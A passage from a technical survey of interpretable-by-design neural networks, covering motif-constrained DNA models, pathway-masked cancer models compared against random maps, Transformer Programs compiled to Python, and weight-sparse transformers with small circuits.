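The part scores rose in every network, but some of the increase occurs because the score uses the output after the network has erased everything outside the diamond. The compact area that remains is more likely to overlap well with a single part. A second measure avoids this problem by using only the position of the strongest response and measuring how much its distance from landmarks such as the head varies from image to image. Across 30 kinds of animal, this variation fell from 0.144 to 0.085 of the image's diagonal in VGG-16, so its filters did become more consistent about where on an animal they respond.

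With templates, all four networks became less accurate at recognising a single animal, and VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. Accuracy at choosing among six animals rose by 1.9 to 8.0 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters clear meanings early in training makes later learning easier. They also added a convolutional layer to the networks with templates, so the changes in accuracy don't measure the templates' effect alone.

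The results for 30 animals are less informative. In that test the network answers yes or no for each animal separately, so if each image shows one animal, always answering no would be right 96.7% of the time. The ordinary VGG-M scored 96.7%, and the version with templates scored 98.0%.

The weights are still not readable, because each filter in VGG-16's extra layer has 4,608 real-valued weights, covering a 3 × 3 area in 512 channels, and no template restricts them. A person can learn that a filter responds to cats' heads, but not how it recognises them or whether it would also respond to a fur hat. In PFNet18, by contrast, people know what each filter computes but not what the result represents. The two methods would be hard to combine. PFNet18 loses much of its accuracy without skip connections, but Zhang and colleagues left out networks that have them because they tend to mix the patterns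 of different filters in one channel.

### Parts that don't fit the template

The template also limits which parts a filter can represent. Its positive area is always a diamond that extends about a quarter of the grid's width in each direction. This suits a head that fills a moderate part of the picture. A snake's body or a giraffe's neck would extend beyond the diamond, and the network would erase the response outside it. A region such as the sky has no centre on which to place the template.

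Shen and colleagues objected in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) that the earlier method can represent only roughly ball-shaped parts. Their compositional network sorts filters into groups and trains the filters in each group to respond to the same regions of an image, which can have any shape. However, because people no longer specify the form of the output in advance, they have to work out what each group represents entirely from examples.

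## Biological networks built from known DNA motifs and pathway maps

Biologists already have catalogues of templates, whereas image researchers had to design theirs or look for them in trained networks. Some catalogues list the short DNA patterns that proteins called transcription factors bind to when they switch genes on or off. Others list pathways, which are groups of genes whose products work together. Network designers have used the DNA patterns as filters and the pathways to decide which units to connect.

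### A motif matrix is already a filter

A transcription factor tolerates some variation in the DNA it binds to, so a single string of letters describes its pattern, or motif, poorly. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) explains the usual alternative, a matrix that gives the probability of each of the four DNA letters at each position of the motif. To score a sequence, biologists convert these probabilities into a position weight matrix. If p(i, j) is the probability of letter j at position i and b(j) is how common that letter is in general, the weight is

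w(i, j) = log₂[p(i, j) / b(j)]

The table shows a made-up motif four letters long, with the weights in brackets. In this example, the four DNA letters are equally common overall, so each b(j) is 0.25.

| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 (−2) | 0.0625 (−2) | 0.8125 (1.70) | 0.0625 (−2) |
| 2 | 0.5 (1) | 0.125 (−1) | 0.125 (−1) | 0.25 (0) |
| 3 | 0.25 (0) | 0.125 (−1) | 0.125 (−1) | 0.5 (1) |
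| 4 | 0.25 (0) | 0.25 (0) | 0.25 (0) | 0.25 (0) |

The sequence GATA scores 1.70 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3.70. Since 2 to the power of 3.70 is 13, GATA is 13 times as likely under the motif as by chance. CATA scores −2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so it is equally likely under the motif and by chance.

A convolutional network performs the same calculation. It receives each DNA letter as a one-hot vector, so a filter with these 16 weights multiplies one weight at each position of GATA by 1 and the other three by 0. The products again sum to 3.70. The *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) also compares first-layer filters to position weight matrices.

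Any filter on DNA letters is also a valid motif matrix, apart from a constant. Suppose training has given one position of an ordinary filter the weights 3, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting log₂ Σ b(j)·2^w(j), which is 1.70 here, turns them into 1.30, −0.70, −0.70 and −1.70, the weights for probabilities of 0.62, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.08. The subtraction lowers every sequence's score by the same amount, which the filter's bias can offset.

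Ordinary filters are hard to interpret because even a valid matrix may not contain a whole motif. *ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) points out that first-layer filters often learn fragments, which deeper layers combine. Several filters may also learn shifted copies of the same motif.

### Filters that must be valid matrices

In *Interpretable Convolution Methods for Learning Genomic Sequence Motifs*, Ploenzke and Irizarry (2018) constrain each filter to one of two templates, a position weight matrix or an information gain matrix, so that people can read its weights as a motif without further processing. They note that the usual procedure often discards a filter's weights and reconstructs a motif from the sequences that activate the filter most.

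An information gain matrix multiplies each probability by the information at that position:

R(i) = Σ p(i, j) · log₂[p(i, j) / b(j)]

R is 0 bits if all four letters are equally likely at a position and 2 bits if the position always holds the same letter. In the example, R is 1.01 bits at position 1, so G gets a weight of 0.82 and the other three letters get 0.06 each.

Ploenzke's software package for the method, *learnMotifs*, enforces the templates by projection. For information gain matrices, the code in Ploenzke's *constraint definitions* sets negative weights to 0 and limits the total at each position to 2. A further step converts the weights to probabilities and back. For position weight matrices, this conversion is the subtraction described above, which the program applies after every epoch, as Ploenzke's *callbacks PWM* shows. The position weight matrix template makes weights comparable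 across filters but doesn't rule out any pattern.

The information gain template is restrictive because it can barely express "any letter but T". If A, C and G each have a probability of one third, their weights are 0.14 and T's is 0, so a forbidden T scores only 0.14 less than an allowed letter. A position weight matrix can subtract several points for it. The conversion also weakens slight preferences by adding 0.05 to every weight at positions whose total is below 1. This would cut position 2 of the example from 0.25 bits to 0.08 unless training restored the difference.

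Penalties can discourage filters from learning fragments or shifted copies of motifs. In *regularizer defintions* (2019), Ploenzke uses an L1 penalty on all the weights and a second penalty that grows towards the ends of the filter, which draws each motif to the middle. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) penalises overlap between filters so that each learns a distinct motif. This penalty is soft, and a long motif can still be split between two filters.

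The evidence for Ploenzke and Irizarry's method is thin. They call their results preliminary in the abstract, and the package includes exercises on artificial DNA. In *learn toy motifs*, the program plants GGGGGGGG in most sequences of one class and CCCCCCCC in most of the other, then trains four filters for 20 epochs to find them. In *shotgun JASPAR motifs*, the filters are fixed copies of the vertebrate motifs in JASPAR, a public database, and training sets only each motif's weight in the final sum. The positive sequences contain up to three planted motifs, so the user can check whether those motifs get the largest weights.

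Neither exercise includes an unconstrained network, so neither can show whether the constraints reduce accuracy. In the JASPAR exercise, 10% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a perfect model would agree with only about 90% of them.

### A network that starts from 862 known motifs

*An intrinsically interpretable neural network architecture for sequence-to-function learning* (Balcı, Ebeid and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger model built around known motifs, called the "totally interpretable sequence-to-function model" (tiSFM). It predicts how open a 300-letter stretch of mouse DNA is in different immune cells. Openness matters because transcription factors can reach open DNA more easily. The model's filters start as 862 position weight matrices from cisBP, another motif database.

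The model works in four steps:

1. It scans the region with every motif and converts each match score to a value between 0 and 1, using a scale and an offset that it learns for each motif.
2. It combines each motif's values along the region into one score.
3. It multiplies each motif's score by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the scores of all the motifs.
4. It predicts openness in each type of cell as a weighted sum of the results.

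If x(t) is a motif's value at position t, the combined score in step 2 is

Σ x(t)·e^(αx(t)) / Σ e^(αx(t))

The gaming detector's matching layer combines its filters in the same way, with 1/τ in place of α. The DNA network learns a separate α for each motif. When α is near zero, the score is an average, which comes close to counting matches, and when α is large, only the best match matters. Balcı and colleagues expected proteins that bind weakly to need several copies of their motif, and the network did learn smaller values of α for the less specific motifs.

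With x now standing for the list of motif scores, steps 3 and 4 are

y = B[σ(Ax) ⊙ x] + γ

where σ is the sigmoid and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. B holds each motif's effect on each cell type, and A holds the motifs' effects on one another.

Balcı and colleagues first trained the model with the filters frozen, then unfroze them and trained for about ten more epochs. In the last step, a penalty on B removed motifs that contributed little. The data cover 512,596 regions in 81 cell types, which they grouped into eight lineages for most tests. They split the regions into ten parts and tested on each in turn.

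The full tiSFM predicted every lineage better than AI-TAC, a conventional convolutional network that other researchers had designed for the same data. This held whether tiSFM's filters were frozen or allowed to change. Excluding its filters, tiSFM has 1.04 million parameters, compared with AI-TAC's 2.97 million. Both models leave most of the variation unexplained. The average R², the share of variance a model explains, was about 0.2, and AI-TAC's ranged from 0.10 for stem cells to 0.31 for myeloid cells.

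This doesn't show that the motif template caused the gain, because the two networks also differ in their pooling, interactions and depth, and AI-TAC's designers had tuned it for a different training objective. The tiSFM variants that Balcı and colleagues describe leave out layers or the final release of the filters. A fairer baseline would keep tiSFM's architecture but start its filters at random. Releasing the filters improved accuracy substantially, so holding them exactly to the catalogue makes the network less accurate.

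### Do the motif names stay true?

A filter's name may become inaccurate once training can change the filter. Balcı and colleagues compared the released filters with the originals using TOMTOM, a program that measures the similarity of motifs. They found that 92% of the filters were still closest to the motif they started from. Many of the others were now closest to a different motif for the same protein or a close relative. For example, the filter for Dlx1 came to resemble the motif for Dlx3.

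Novakovsky and colleagues got a very different result on the same immune-cell data. Their network, ExplaiNN, gives each filter its own small subnetwork and takes a weighted sum of the subnetworks' outputs. When they set the filters to 300 to 1,492 JASPAR motifs and froze them, the network did much worse than AI-TAC. When training could change the filters, accuracy came close to AI-TAC's, but more than 35% of the filters no longer significantly matched their original motifs. One filter changed from the TFAP2C motif to the motif for EBF1, a protein that B cells need, so its original label would have identified the wrong protein.

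Several differences could explain the conflict. tiSFM's filters were trained only after the rest of the network had adapted to them, and only for a few epochs. The motif catalogues also differ, and Novakovsky and colleagues suspect that many of their JASPAR motifs were irrelevant to immune cells. The tests differ in strictness too, because a filter can change a lot and still be closer to its starting motif than to any other in the set.

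ExplaiNN can also learn its filters from scratch, leaving researchers to name them afterwards. On the immune data, a version with 300 such filters came within 1–2% of AI-TAC's average correlation. In another test, the network predicted where 50 transcription factors bind. JASPAR sorts their motifs into 33 groups, and ExplaiNN found 19 of these with 100 filters and 21 with 300. DanQ, a more complex unconstrained network, also yielded 19 when the researchers examined its filters. Starting from a catalogue may therefore be unnecessary if the architecture encourages filters to learn whole motifs.

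Adding up separate subnetworks reduces accuracy more when motifs work in combination. On fruit-fly enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost gene activity, ExplaiNN's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with measured activity for one group and 0.71 for another. DeepSTARR, an unconstrained network, reached 0.68 and 0.74. It had learned that certain pairs of different motifs have more effect when they are close together, which ExplaiNN's design can't represent.

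### Reading tiSFM's final layer

The table of weights B is tiSFM's main explanation. For B cells, it gives large weights to the motifs of Pax5 and Ebf1, two known early regulators of those cells. Both ranked among the top ten motifs in all ten training runs. Building a similar table from AI-TAC required a post-hoc analysis.

A filter can represent a DNA motif accurately but be named after the wrong protein, because some proteins have almost identical motifs. For blood stem cells, the model consistently picked out Hoxc9, which has no established role there. Balcı and colleagues think the protein involved is probably Hoxa9, which has an established role in these cells and nearly the same motif.

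B also leaves out part of the calculation, because a motif affects the prediction both directly through B and indirectly through A, which changes the scores of other motifs. The protein Ctcf has the largest total influence in A but isn't among the top motifs for any cell type in B, so someone who read only B could conclude that Ctcf has little effect on the model's predictions. With 862 motifs, A has 743,044 weights, or 72% of the parameters outside the filters. Each weight represents the effect of one named motif on another, but there are too many for anyone to read them all.

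Some versions of tiSFM also change the DNA input before scanning it. A self-attention layer, which mixes information from different positions, adds its output to the one-hot letters. Balcı and colleagues suggest that this lets the model match motifs more flexibly, as releasing the filters does. But a high score then no longer guarantees that the original DNA contains the motif, so frozen filters are less transparent than they look. Balcı and colleagues prefer releasing the filters, whose changes anyone can inspect.

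### Pathway maps as wiring

In other biological networks, the template determines which units connect but leaves the values of the weights free. P-NET (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, 2021) predicts whether a patient's prostate cancer has spread. Each gene has three inputs, which record mutations, extra copies and lost copies and feed into a unit representing that gene (*A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, 2023). Gene units connect to pathway units, and these connect to broader pathways through five layers, following the Reactome database.

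A mask enforces the map. If M(i, j) is 1 when Reactome places gene j in pathway i, and 0 otherwise, the pathway unit computes

h(i) = f(Σ M(i, j) · W(i, j) · x(j) + c(i))

where x(j) is the output of gene j's unit, W holds the learned weights, c(i) is a bias and f is a simple function. For example, a pathway unit whose row of M is 1, 0, 1, 0 receives only the first and third of four genes. Training can't restore a masked connection, because the 0 also blocks its gradient. A full layer joining 9,229 genes, the number in P-NET, to 1,000 pathways would have 9.2 million weights. If the mask removed 98% of them, about 185,000 would remain.

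The mask ensures that a unit named after a pathway receives signals only from that pathway's genes, so the name is accurate in that narrow sense. But the weights can take any value, so the unit's output need not measure how active the pathway is. P-NET ranks its units by importance scores from DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the units that contributed to it.

Elmarakeby and colleagues report that P-NET predicted better than other models, including dense networks, which have no mask. A dense network has far more weights to fit to data from about a thousand patients, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of the biological map from the benefit of having fewer connections.

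### Replacing the map with a random one

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, separated the effect of sparsity from that of biology by randomizing the biological information while keeping the number of connections the same. They found 20 pathway-based models and could run 15 of them. In masked networks like P-NET, they gave each unit as many connections as before but chose them at random. They trained and tested both versions on 20 random 80/20 splits of the data. The random versions used settings chosen for the biological ones, which if anything put them at a disadvantage.

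The table shows seven of the models. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of survival a model predicts correctly.

| Model | What it predicts | Measure | Biological map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
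| BINN | Disease type from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937 to 0.958 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of a cancer | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Response to drugs | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The random version was significantly better for DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN, though only by 0.005 to 0.013. The difference wasn't significant for the other 12 models. Caranzano and colleagues repeated the test on five of the models with 30 random maps and found that the original random map had not performed unusually well by chance.

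P-NET comes closest to being an exception. Its AUC was 0.896 with random links between genes and pathways, 0.887 with random links between pathways, and 0.892 with both, and it scored higher with the biological map than with any of these. Scores vary by 0.02 to 0.03 between splits, so a comparison over 20 splits could easily miss a true advantage of 0.01, but the results make an advantage of 0.05 very unlikely.

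Ties are also uninformative when the task leaves little room for a difference. PASNet's AUC of 0.600 isn't far above guessing, so neither map helped it much. PINNet scores close to perfect, and its parallel unmasked connections let genes affect the prediction without going through the pathway units. A network that relies mainly on those connections would do equally well with any map.

Caranzano and colleagues then tested whether the biological networks had the right level of sparsity, even if they did not have the right connections. They varied the share of missing connections from 60% to 99% in five models. The biological level was never significantly better than the best alternative, and it was significantly worse in BINN and DeepKEGG. The comparison slightly favours the alternatives because they chose the best level using the test data. They recommend choosing the level by validation,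 like any other setting.

They offer several reasons why real pathways might not help. Databases leave out many genes, and they describe pathways as fixed, although pathways change with disease and cell state. A unit may also learn a mixture of unrelated signals that doesn't correspond to its pathway. They suggest trying networks of interacting proteins, which cover more genes. If their explanations are right, better maps might still beat random ones.

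### Same accuracy, different explanations

If a network built from a biological map and one built from a random map are equally accurate, the biological map probably adds little to prediction on those data, though it may still be correct. A tie is fairly good news for someone who wants named units, because naming them doesn't reduce accuracy. But the model's accuracy is then not evidence for the pathways it highlights, since a network built from arbitrary groups of genes predicts just as well.

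This result differs from the one for image networks, where random filters were less accurate than edge and line detectors. It also differs from what happened when Novakovsky and colleagues let their motif filters change. Training on the data turned an irrelevant motif into a relevant one, so the finished weights showed that the starting template was wrong. A mask can't change in this way, so if a database omits a gene from a pathway, the trained network will omit it too, whatever the patients' data contain.

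Caranzano and colleagues argue that the biological maps have no clear advantage in interpretability either. In DeepKEGG, 21 of the 100 most important features in the biological version had known links to tumours, compared with 20 in the random version. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes scored significantly higher than other genes with both the biological and the random map. The feature rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.40 in PASNet and 0.56 in BINN.

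These tests concern the input features, which keep their real names under a random map. They don't cover pathway identification, the main promise of P-NET, because a random network has no pathways to identify. The correlations are also hard to judge without knowing how closely two training runs of the same biological model would agree. A correlation of 0.56 would mean that the map made almost no difference to the ranking if those runs correlated at only 0.6, but a large difference if they correlated at 0.95.

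Supporters of pathway maps cite the stability of the hidden units. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (2026) reproduces the original P-NET results in new software. It reports that the importance scores of P-NET's hidden units were more stable than those of other deep models, and concludes that including pathways makes interpretations more reliable. Stability is a better argument than accuracy because it concerns the hidden units, which are the part of the network that people interpret. But sparsity alone might produce this stability. To show that the pathways contribute, the scores would also have to be more stable than those of a random network with the same number of connections.

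Stable scores can also be misleading. A pathway unit with many connections might score highly in every run just because of its position in the network. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023) checked P-NET for unstable scores by retraining it from different starting weights, and for this bias by training it on artificial control data. It then corrected the importance scores. If a pathway ranks highly on both the control data and the patients' data, its rank comes at least partly from the map and is weak evidence of a role in prostate cancer.

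## Transformers trained so that their weights can be rewritten as programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, constrain both how the units in a network connect and what they compute, whereas pathway maps constrain only the connections. Every attention head and feed-forward unit must take the form of a program statement, so a computer can automatically convert the trained network into Python code.

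They apply this template to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head calculates a query, a key and a value from each position's list. It then compares one position's query with every key and returns a mixture of the values, weighted towards those whose keys match best. Feed-forward units then transform each position's list separately. In an ordinary transformer, these parts all add their results to the same numbers, which makes it hard to trace where any information came from.

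### Statements that training fills in

Friedman and colleagues give every variable its own slot. Each variable takes one of k values, stored as a one-hot vector. The network starts with two variables, the token and its position, and each head writes its result to a new slot without changing the others. A network with two layers, one head per layer and k = 10 therefore ends with four variables, or 40 numbers per position.

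Each head has three one-hot gates that select its query, key and value variables. A k × k table of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in every row, specifies which key value matches each query value. The head copies the value from the nearest matching position, or from a start marker if nothing matches. With two variables and k = 10, the gates allow 2³ combinations and the table allows 10¹⁰, so training selects one of 80 billion versions of the same program statement.

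Other heads count the matching positions instead of copying from one of them. A feed-forward unit reads two variables and outputs one, so it can be written as a lookup table, with at most k² entries when both inputs are ordinary variables. Only the last step, a classifier with real-valued weights, has no such template. It adds up a score for each possible answer and picks the highest.

During training, each choice is a weighted mixture of the options, so that gradient descent can adjust it. The weights come from a softmax like the one in the gaming detector's matching layer. Random noise is added to each option's learned score, and the softmax temperature τ falls from 3 to 0.01. Without the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 0 get 66% and 34% of the weight at τ = 3, and the first gets nearly all of it at τ = 0.01. After training, the program keeps only the highest-scoring option for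 each choice. This makes the template a hard constraint on the finished network, as rounding does for CR2N's logical rules.

### One attention head as code

In the simplest task, the network reads alternating letters and numbers and has to predict the number that followed the same letter earlier. For the sequence a 1 b 2 b 2 a, the answer is 1. Friedman and colleagues trained a network with two layers and one head in each. The first head learned to copy the previous token:

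| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of the first head | start marker | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The second head can read three variables: the token, the position and the first head's output. Its query gate is (1, 0, 0), its key gate is (0, 0, 1) and its value gate is (1, 0, 0). In its table, the row for "a" has its 1 in the column for "a", and the rows for the other letters follow the same pattern. In simplified Python, the head is:

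```python
def matches(letter_here, token_before):
    if letter_here == "a":
        return token_before == "a"
    if letter_here == "b":
        return token_before == "b"
    # c and d work the same way

answer = copy_token_from_nearest(matches)
```

The token at position 7 is "a". Only position 2 has "a" as its previous token, so the head copies the 1 found there. If the letter is new, the head copies the start marker, which the classifier can translate into "unknown". The trained program answered every test sequence correctly.

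### Accuracy on small tasks

Friedman and colleagues then tried seven harder tasks, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for checking brackets and up to 8 for the rest. The table gives the share of output tokens the best program got right, and its length before and after it was automatically shortened.

| Task | Tokens correct | Lines of code | Lines after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sequence | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
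| Count how often each token occurs | 100.0% | 324 | 160 |
| Count the tokens that share a frequency | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

Ordinary transformers were more accurate on most of these tasks. The exceptions were the two counting tasks, possibly because the template includes a head that counts. When the researchers raised the maximum length and the number of different tokens from 8 to 16, accuracy fell for both kinds of network, but much more for the constrained ones. In the hardest case, they were over 50 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones.

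The template itself can express good solutions for longer sequences. To reverse a sequence, one attention head can find the end marker, which gives the length, a feed-forward unit can subtract the current position from that length, and another head can copy the token at the resulting position. Friedman and colleagues gave a small network this solution's attention heads and the right inputs for its feed-forward unit, then trained it. The network got 99.9% of tokens right in two of three runs and 80.8% in the third. Starting from random values, the same network reached only 23% to 24%. When only the first head's choice of variables started at random, it reached 36% to 44%. The main obstacle therefore seems to be finding the right attention pattern by gradient descent.

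The constrained networks did better on short pieces of real text. Training sorts the words into groups several times, and the program reads the group numbers, because a table with a row for each of 10,000 words would be enormous. Both kinds of transformer in the results table started from the same ready-made word vectors. The simple baseline gives each word its most common label in entity recognition and treats a text as an unordered collection of words in the other tasks.

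| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people, places and organisations (F1) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question (accuracy) | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review (accuracy) | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (accuracy) | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topic (accuracy) | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

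These results don't rule out that the template reduces accuracy on language tasks. In three of the four classification tasks, a baseline that ignores word order comes within about two points of the best result, so these tasks hardly test what attention adds. The transformers gain most over the baseline when classifying questions by type, and on that task the constrained network trails the ordinary transformer by three points. The ordinary transformers were also small and trained on small datasets.

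### Readable lines, unreadable programs

A person can reverse a sequence with three short statements, while the learned program takes 713 lines even after shortening. The learned programs also work differently from human-written ones. In a sorting program, one head checks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling the later ones, and the classifier then raises the scores of those digits. Each rule is a reasonable guess about where a digit will end up, but no single part of the program sorts the sequence. Friedman and colleagues describe the programs for complex tasks as collections of readable features rather than single readable algorithms, and acknowledge that these can be complicated and unintuitive.

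The word groups also vary in how easy they are to interpret. In the entity-recognition program, one group includes Australia, France, Spain and England, and another contains mostly prepositions such as "at". One easily understood rule is that a preposition before a word makes the program more likely to label the word as a place. Another group begins with "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper", and a rule about that group is hard to interpret.

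The evidence that people can follow the programs comes from researchers reading their own programs. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) read two programs that rank tokens by frequency, each with 96 heads and feed-forward units and more than 2,000 lines. They could explain particular mistakes but could not work out either program's full method.

The program can be hard to interpret even when every statement in its code is clear, because the answer can depend on a sum of real-valued weights, much as in the early prototype of the gaming detector. For example, given the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the program outputs 4 4 1 instead of 4 3 1. At the second position, one head correctly counts four 4s. Without that count, the classifier's scores would be 15.89 for 3 and 15.80 for 4, and the program would correctly output 3. The count lowers the score for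 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program outputs 4.

### Whole answers and printed programs

Lee and colleagues also question the usual practice of measuring accuracy token by token. If a network gets 95% of tokens right and its errors are independent, only 70% of its seven-token answers are entirely correct. They trained 240 networks for each of nine tasks and reported the best. They then tried to improve the results, mainly by changing the training examples.

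| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct | Whole answers correct after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check brackets of two types | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Count the tokens that share a frequency | 98.4% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% |
| Add numbers of one or two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% |
| Add, with letters marking each digit | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% |

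The 57.6% score for ranking overstates the gain from better examples, if it measures that gain at all. The network was larger, the test sequences had a different mix, and the score comes from the smooth network before its choices became discrete.

A smooth network can be much more accurate than the program extracted from it. Partway through training, one smooth network for addition got 90.5% of answers right, but the program extracted at that moment got 14.2%. In another experiment, five smooth networks all exceeded 99.89% accuracy at some point in training on the shared-frequency task, and their final programs scored 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%. As with CR2N, researchers therefore have to measure accuracy after the choices become discrete.

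Reading the code helped Lee and colleagues explain an error that testing had missed. A program for counting tokens got every test example right, but a logic solver searching for wrong answers found that it answered "six" when given seven 4s. The code showed that the program's counting head had correctly found seven, but the classifier had no label for seven because no training example had needed one. After they added training examples with larger counts, each of five retrained networks answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. Another network with the same settings as the original had also failed on 36 inputs whose answers included six, a label it did have, so the missing label wasn't the only problem.

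Running a network on every possible input works for any network, even one without readable code. The code was useful for explaining the failure. The solver uses the network's discrete choices, but it slows down quickly as inputs get longer. For the shared-frequency program, it took about 100 minutes on inputs of seven tokens and had not finished after eight hours on inputs of eight.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

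*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025), the most direct successor, changes how the mixtures sharpen during training and lets a head combine its table of matches with continuous scores. Accuracy rose from the original method's 66.8% to 91.8% on the shared-frequency task, and from 76.4% to 80.8% on frequency ranking. For classifying questions, the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%.

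The largest of these gains depends on a weak baseline. Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4% on the shared-frequency task, higher than the redesigned method's 91.8%. Lai-Dang and colleagues also count lines differently, as active rules and operations, so their counts can't be compared with those from 2023. When Lee and colleagues tested their own version of the redesign on frequency ranking, average token accuracy over five runs fell from 81.8% to 65.0%, though their version may differ from the original in important ways.

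The redesigned networks are still less accurate on longer inputs. When reversing sequences, they got 99.99% of tokens right at lengths of up to 8 tokens, 83.1% at 16 tokens, and 59.4% at 16 tokens with twice as many different symbols. Lai-Dang and colleagues add that their networks can't yet generate text, because they can't produce outputs of varying length.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, loosen the template to get shorter programs. The variables are ordinary numbers instead of choices from a list. Each head learns to copy a number from one position, and each feed-forward unit is a tiny unrestricted network that usually reads two numbers. After training, a program tests whether a head always copies from a fixed distance back, or from the largest or smallest recent value. Another program searches for a formula, such as 2u₁ + u₂, that reproduces each feed-forward unit's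 outputs. The code is compact, but part of it is a post-hoc explanation, since the formulas come from fitting examples. On small algorithmic tasks, the method performed about as well as an earlier method for a different type of network.

Some ordinary transformers may not need a template. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite trained transformers in RASP, the programming language on which Friedman and colleagues modelled their statements, and then search for a small part of the program that is enough to do the task. They often found simple programs in small transformers that had learned to handle sequences longer than those in training. For such networks, a template's advantage is that it guarantees a printable program in advance, though not necessarily a simple one.

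### Requiring most weights to be zero

A looser constraint has worked on a more realistic task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers to predict the next token in Python code, using about 35 billion tokens of computer-generated examples. They required most weights to be zero but prescribed no form for the others. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Which connections exist is determined during training, rather than taken from a database as in pathway networks.

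After each training step, the method applies a kind of projection that keeps the largest weights in every matrix by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps usually shrinks over the first half of training, so the network starts dense and has time to learn useful connections. With so few connections left, the network can't easily spread one concept across many units.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. A circuit is the smallest set of units that can still do the task when every other unit is frozen at its average activity. They counted a task as done at an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. When sparse and dense networks predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse networks were about one sixteenth as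 large. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact made the network much worse at the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

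In another circuit, the network estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors, and the full network did fail to close long nested lists correctly. The prediction also held for dense networks of similar ability, which were trained without the sparsity constraint.

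These circuits are small partly because each covers a single skill. Gao and colleagues chose three skills that looked simple, and a researcher spent about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The components for counting brackets have about 1,500 connections if helper units are included, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance. Freezing units at their average is a fairly weak test of faithfulness, and the circuits don't fully pass stricter tests.

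A weight that is easy to explain in one circuit may do something else in another, so a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually. It uses Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, as a dense comparison.

### What sparsity costs

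If a network's total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by widening the network without adding nonzero weights, but this increases computation. Their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks that predict about as well.

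Better software can recover only part of this. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. One widely used processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on other work, including operations on scattered weights. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips would handle scattered weights less efficiently, because each weight needs its own route from memory.

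They also struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models as skilled as GPT-3, but think sparse networks will probably never match the most capable models of their time.

### Prescribing the form or only the number

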